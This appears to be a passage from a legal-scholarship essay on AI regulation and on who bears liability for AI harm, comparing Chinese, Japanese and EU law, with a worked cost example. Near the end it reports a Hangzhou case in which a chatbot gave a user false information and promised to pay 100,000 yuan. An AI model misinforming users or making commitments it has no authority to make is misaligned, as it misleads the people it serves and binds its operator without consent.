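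China has issued binding rules on particular uses of AI while delaying a general law. It can change course quickly, as it did with its rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft, which Kawashima calls strongly regulatory, that covered everything from developing a model to offering it to the public. By July seven government bodies had jointly issued a version in which they put much more emphasis on innovation, for example by exempting research that does not lead to a public service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, found similar adjustments in self-driving cars and finance, where local pilot projects contributed to national standards.

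China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023 and again in 2024, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law instead. In June 2026, Sun wrote that China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law.

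By 2024, scholars had already published two full proposals: a scholars' draft and the second version of a Model AI Law. In that year's symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, one contribution made giving equal weight to safety and development the core aim of a statute, which is easy to accept because it postpones the choice between them.

In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei Xiaying (2025) thinks the time for a unified AI law has not fully come. Mei's reasons are that legislators have not yet changed how they think about the subject, that the law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent, and that a unified law would need new and systematic content. Mei would base such a law on two concepts, deep-learning algorithms and the relation between people and machines. These are close to Ji's two main concerns, the unpredictability of deep learning and who really decides.

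Waiting also has drawbacks. Wang Yi finds that China's scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. A commentary published by Fudan University, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), notes that the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to appear, and recommends legislating for AI in small, fast steps. Like agile governance, this approach suits technical standards better than procedural rights.

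Chinese scholars also disagree about where China fits among foreign approaches to AI regulation. *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025) calls Europe a strict parent and the United States a night watchman, and groups China with Britain as a "companion" that guides companies while working with them. This grouping presents China favourably and obscures a large difference between the two countries. Britain has relied mainly on existing regulators and non-binding principles, whereas Chinese providers of many public AI services must register their algorithms and pass security assessments.

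Shen Wei and Chen Xu'anli (2025), at Ji's law school, take these differences more seriously than his 2020 editorial did. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, they argue that the laws of the EU, the United States and China offer a basis for agreement, but that international law is needed to reconcile them. They want China to influence other countries through its own rules, which it makes quickly and separately for each use of AI, and to promote a mix of binding and non-binding international law. To influence other countries this way, China would first have to show that its rules work at home, and other governments would ask what rights those rules give to people harmed by AI.

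## Who should bear the loss when an AI system does harm?

Ji says much less about compensation than about the power of courts. In his 2019 article on legal argumentation, he does not divide liability among the developer, maker, operator and user of an AI system, or discuss insurance or legal personality for machines. The article contains maxims that lawyers could use to argue about a loss. Readers looking for rules have to turn to other authors, who disagree about how far existing law needs to change.

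### Why AI accidents are hard to assign

The German criminal lawyer Jan Joerden describes a driver in thick fog whose navigation system tells him to turn right. He obeys, and the car plunges into the Rhine at a point where people can cross only by boat. He and his passenger drown. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*, uses the case to show the limits of negligence. The maker of an ordinary navigation system could have foreseen wrong directions in fog and programmed the system to stop drivers at the water. But if the system kept learning after its sale and the error came from what it had learned, the maker may have had no way to foresee it.

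Chu writes about criminal law and would accept some of this gap, because punishment should be a last resort. Compensation is different because somebody always bears the loss, and if no company pays, it falls on the drowned passenger's family.

A modern version of the case would involve more companies. One might train the model, another build it into the car and a third update the maps, while the driver decides when to trust the system. Each could blame the others in court, as Ji feared. The family would also have to find the error in a system that its developers may not fully understand.

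### The maxims in Ji's article

Ji reprints sixty-four legal maxims that the German jurist Gerhard Struck collected, several of which concern accidents. One is that whoever is at fault answers for the consequences. Another is that the law protects those who have fulfilled their duty of care. A third is that owners bear accidental damage, which traditionally means that the owner of the damaged thing takes the loss when nobody is to blame. A fourth is that the parties share equally in case of doubt.

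These maxims lead to different results. If a self-learning delivery robot wrecks a parked bicycle and nobody was careless, the third maxim leaves the loss with the cyclist, while the fourth might split it. Ji presents the list as a tool for finding and ordering arguments and admits that it is uneven and unfinished. A lawyer could use it to prepare a case, but a robot company couldn't work out from it how much insurance to buy.

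Chinese law had a version of the fourth maxim, called "fair liability", which let courts divide a loss between two parties, neither of whom was at fault. In his 2021 English article, Ji complained that the term was very important in legal reasoning but had no clear definition. Without one, neither the company nor the victim could predict its share of a loss, which is a good reason not to rely on fair liability for AI. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, allows such a division only where another legal provision calls for it.

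### Three liability rules and an example

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Under product liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. This is often called strict liability, but the victim still has to show the defect, and for a faulty design this can come close to showing carelessness.

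This example uses invented numbers. A developer makes a household robot that would cause its user an expected harm of 100 if nobody took precautions. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The developer can spend 30 on testing, which cuts the expected harm by 50. The user can put time and effort worth 10 into following the instructions, which cuts it by 20.

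| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Developer only | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Society does best when both the developer and the user take care. Strict liability with full compensation does not achieve this. The developer tests the robot, because 30 for testing plus 50 in compensation is less than the 100 it would otherwise pay. But the user gets back every loss and so has no financial reason to spend 10 on preventing one, which leaves the total cost at 80.

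Now suppose careless users lose their compensation. A careless user would bear the remaining harm of 50, so spending 10 on care is worthwhile. If the user is careful, the developer still prefers to test, because it would pay 60 in total (30 for testing and 30 in compensation) instead of 80. Both take care, and the total cost falls to 70.

Negligence also produces a total cost of 70 if courts require exactly the testing that costs 30. The developer tests to avoid liability, and the user takes care because nobody will compensate them for the remaining harm. The two rules differ in who bears that harm. Under negligence, the user bears 40 and the developer 30. Under strict liability with the defence, the user bears 10 and the developer 60, although the developer may recover part of this by charging a higher price.

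The defence can work even if careless users lose only part of their compensation. In this example, losing more than a fifth of it would cost them over 10, which is enough to make care worthwhile. China's Civil Code takes this milder approach, allowing courts to reduce the compensation of victims who contributed to their own loss.

### Accidents that several people can prevent

The reasoning behind the example comes from the economic analysis of law, which Morita (2017) applies to AI in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方*. Morita, a law professor at Tohoku University in Japan, starts from the premise that no one can build a perfect AI system. Developers cannot prepare for every situation, so safety also depends on the maker, who can add a fail-safe, and on the user, who has to respect the system's limits. The maker needs accurate information from the developer, and the user needs it from the maker. A company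 that advertises its system's abilities but fails to explain its limits is therefore more likely to be at fault.

Morita is mainly concerned with injured strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, because they had no chance to negotiate beforehand. He would leave harm to users, as in the robot example, largely to their contracts, with consumer law protecting the weaker side. But the same incentive problem arises with strangers. If the law made only the developer pay, whatever the others did, the maker and the user would have less reason to be careful. He therefore recommends either negligence or strict liability with a defence based on carelessness.

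He weighs three considerations when choosing between them. First, negligence rules make people act carefully but don't limit how often they act. A company that meets the standard of care has no reason to limit the number of robots it sells unless it must also pay for the harm that remains. Second, courts can judge whether a user followed instructions more easily than whether a developer did enough testing. Morita thinks it is therefore often better to examine the user's conduct first and make the developer or maker pay if the user did nothing wrong. Third, the remaining loss should fall on whoever can best absorb or insure it. With self-driving cars, that will often be a large carmaker rather than the start-up that wrote the software or the person in the driver's seat.

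Morita concludes that Japanese law already has roughly the right structure. The Civil Code generally requires negligence for liability, while product liability is strict for manufacturing defects and closer to negligence for design and warning defects. He tells companies that legal uncertainty is usually a poor reason to avoid AI, and warns legislators against exempting the industry from liability in order to promote it.

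This conclusion is less reassuring for victims, because Morita assumes for most of his analysis that everyone can prove what caused an accident. He admits that opaque systems will make such proof extremely difficult, and suggests shifting the burden of proof or regulating safety directly. A company with few assets also has too little to lose from a very large claim. Compulsory insurance would pay the victim, but the insurer would need deductibles or variable premiums to keep the company careful. These additions matter more for AI than the choice between his two preferred rules.

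### Liu Yanhong's objection

Liu Yanhong would question whether AI needs a separate discussion. In 2015 a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, and lawyers cited the accident as an example of how AI challenges the law. Liu replies that the robot was an ordinary automated machine running its program, and that the death was like other industrial accidents. By the lawyers' reasoning, a tractor that injured a farmer would also have been an AI problem. Liu likewise criticizes articles that treat theft from cash machines as a new problem of the AI age, since China has had cash machines since 1987.

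Liu's deeper argument is that legal concepts work as a system, so lawyers who invent a new one to solve a single problem may create several others. If an AI system had rights, for example, lawyers would have to decide whether engineers would need its permission to change its program or could still own it. These questions don't arise under existing law, because lawyers look for the people responsible. If technology changes what careful people have to do, Liu thinks familiar law still applies, only in a new setting.

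Much of this is convincing. Morita reaches a similar result for Japan by a different method. Zhang Anyi's *Artificial Intelligence Infringement* also argues that AI cannot overturn the existing legal system and that product liability can control its risks.

But applying old law to new settings can be hard. *Trial Difficulties and Countermeasures of Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 220 Chinese judgments, found that the duty of care owed by developers and users was not clearly understood. Until judges settle that duty, negligence law gives companies little guidance. Wang Liming (2018) wrote in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* that liability for wrongful harm was one of the parts of civil law that needed adjusting. Ning and Li (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, proposed treating AI as a product, making its designers strictly liable alongside its producers, and requiring the defendant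 to disprove a design defect. Liu could accept such changes without giving up the main point, since they alter who must prove what but not the basic concepts.

Liu does not mention Ji, and most of the positions Liu's article criticizes, such as criminal punishment for robots, are not ones Ji takes in his work on courts. Liu's criticism does not refute Ji's argument there that people must be able to contest a decision, because money cannot replace that ability. A defendant who spends two extra years in prison because of a biased program needs a new hearing much more than a payment, and has to be able to examine how the program reached its result to get either. Liu comes close to agreeing, warning in the same article that developers could hide their own prejudices or commercial interests in court software, and that people would find it much harder to obtain a remedy.

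### Should the machine pay?

In *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, the American lawyer Weaver (2019) takes the opposite view from Liu on legal personality. He separates AI that mainly makes life convenient from AI that helps people do their work better, and thinks people have a duty to supervise only the second kind. If the supervisor is not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the system caused the harm, and the product has no defect, Weaver would make the AI system a legal person that pays from insurance or a reserve fund. He expects this to compensate victims quickly and encourage manufacturers to innovate.

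The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, whose work Chu reports, likewise sees no conceptual barrier to holding robots responsible. Since robots own nothing, the law could require their users to buy insurance or put money into an account for each robot. Shi Guanbin's compulsory insurance fund would do much the same.

Liu's decisive answer is that people would still be paying, since they buy the insurance. A legislator can set up a fund without declaring the robot a person. Legal personality could even harm victims if the law limited their claims to the robot's own fund, because the manufacturer would no longer have to worry about losses beyond it. Companies already have limited liability, but their owners and managers can lose money or their jobs, whereas losing money doesn't matter to a robot.

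### What the Chinese proposals would do

The Shanghai guidelines from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC, 2019) rejected legal personality for the AI of the time. They describe AI products as "tools", for which designers, producers, operators and users are responsible. Those at fault share liability according to their degree of fault, and hackers are liable for the harm they cause. The guidelines recommend insurance or similar mechanisms to spread losses from dangers that nobody could have predicted during early development.

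This would cover the self-learning navigation system, at least in principle. But the guidelines do not specify who should buy the insurance or how much it should pay. They also base liability on fault, even though they state elsewhere that developers increasingly struggle to explain their own algorithms. A victim who has to prove the developer's fault would find those algorithms even harder to explain.

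*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), deals better with proof. Ordinary providers pay if they breach their duties under the law. For "critical AI", which regulators would identify based on its importance and potential for harm, the provider pays unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This is still a negligence rule, but the provider has to produce the evidence. Users who are at fault pay too.

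Victims of a defective AI product can also claim from its producer and seller. In serious cases, they can seek punitive damages if someone knew of a serious safety risk and did nothing. Providers must tell users about a system's limits, which fits Morita's point about passing information on. A company with an effective compliance programme may receive lighter official penalties, but the draft does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

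The draft's insurance provisions are weaker because they only encourage companies to take out a policy. Victims can claim directly from an insurer, and whoever caused the harm pays any shortfall, but if an uninsured start-up goes bankrupt, the victim may get nothing. The draft also does not cover free and open-source AI, so people harmed by such systems would have to rely on general law.

One article outside the liability chapter comes closer to Ji's theory. It gives people whose rights or interests an AI system may significantly affect the right to demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have the provider redo it with human participation. If a program wrongly refuses someone's loan application, these rights could be more useful to them than a claim for damages.

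### Europe's new rules and AI agents

The EU has changed product liability instead of creating a separate regime for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

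The directive still requires victims to prove a defect but makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Courts may reduce compensation for careless victims, as in the robot example. Unforeseeable errors remain a problem in Europe too, because manufacturers can still generally defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

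The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discriminatory hiring decisions. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with such claims by making fault and causation easier to prove under national law. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European law therefore offers more help to an injured pedestrian than to a rejected job applicant, whose case is closer to those that worry Ji.

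Chinese courts have begun to face similar questions. In a case that became public in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise of its own and that this promise did not bind the company. The court treated the chatbot as a service, applied negligence instead of product liability, and dismissed the claim because the company had taken reasonable care.

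AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and buying, make this question harder because their mistakes can cost money before anyone has read the output. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on another firm's general-purpose model, and the agent buys the wrong tickets because of an error in that model. Under the scholars' draft, the travel company would be the main target of a claim. The model's provider would share liability if it knew or should have known that the travel company was using the model illegally and failed to act, but not if the model was open-source. That test suits deliberate misuse, but it does little for a travel company that used the model lawfully and could not have found the error. That company would have to rely on product liability or the terms of its contract with the provider.
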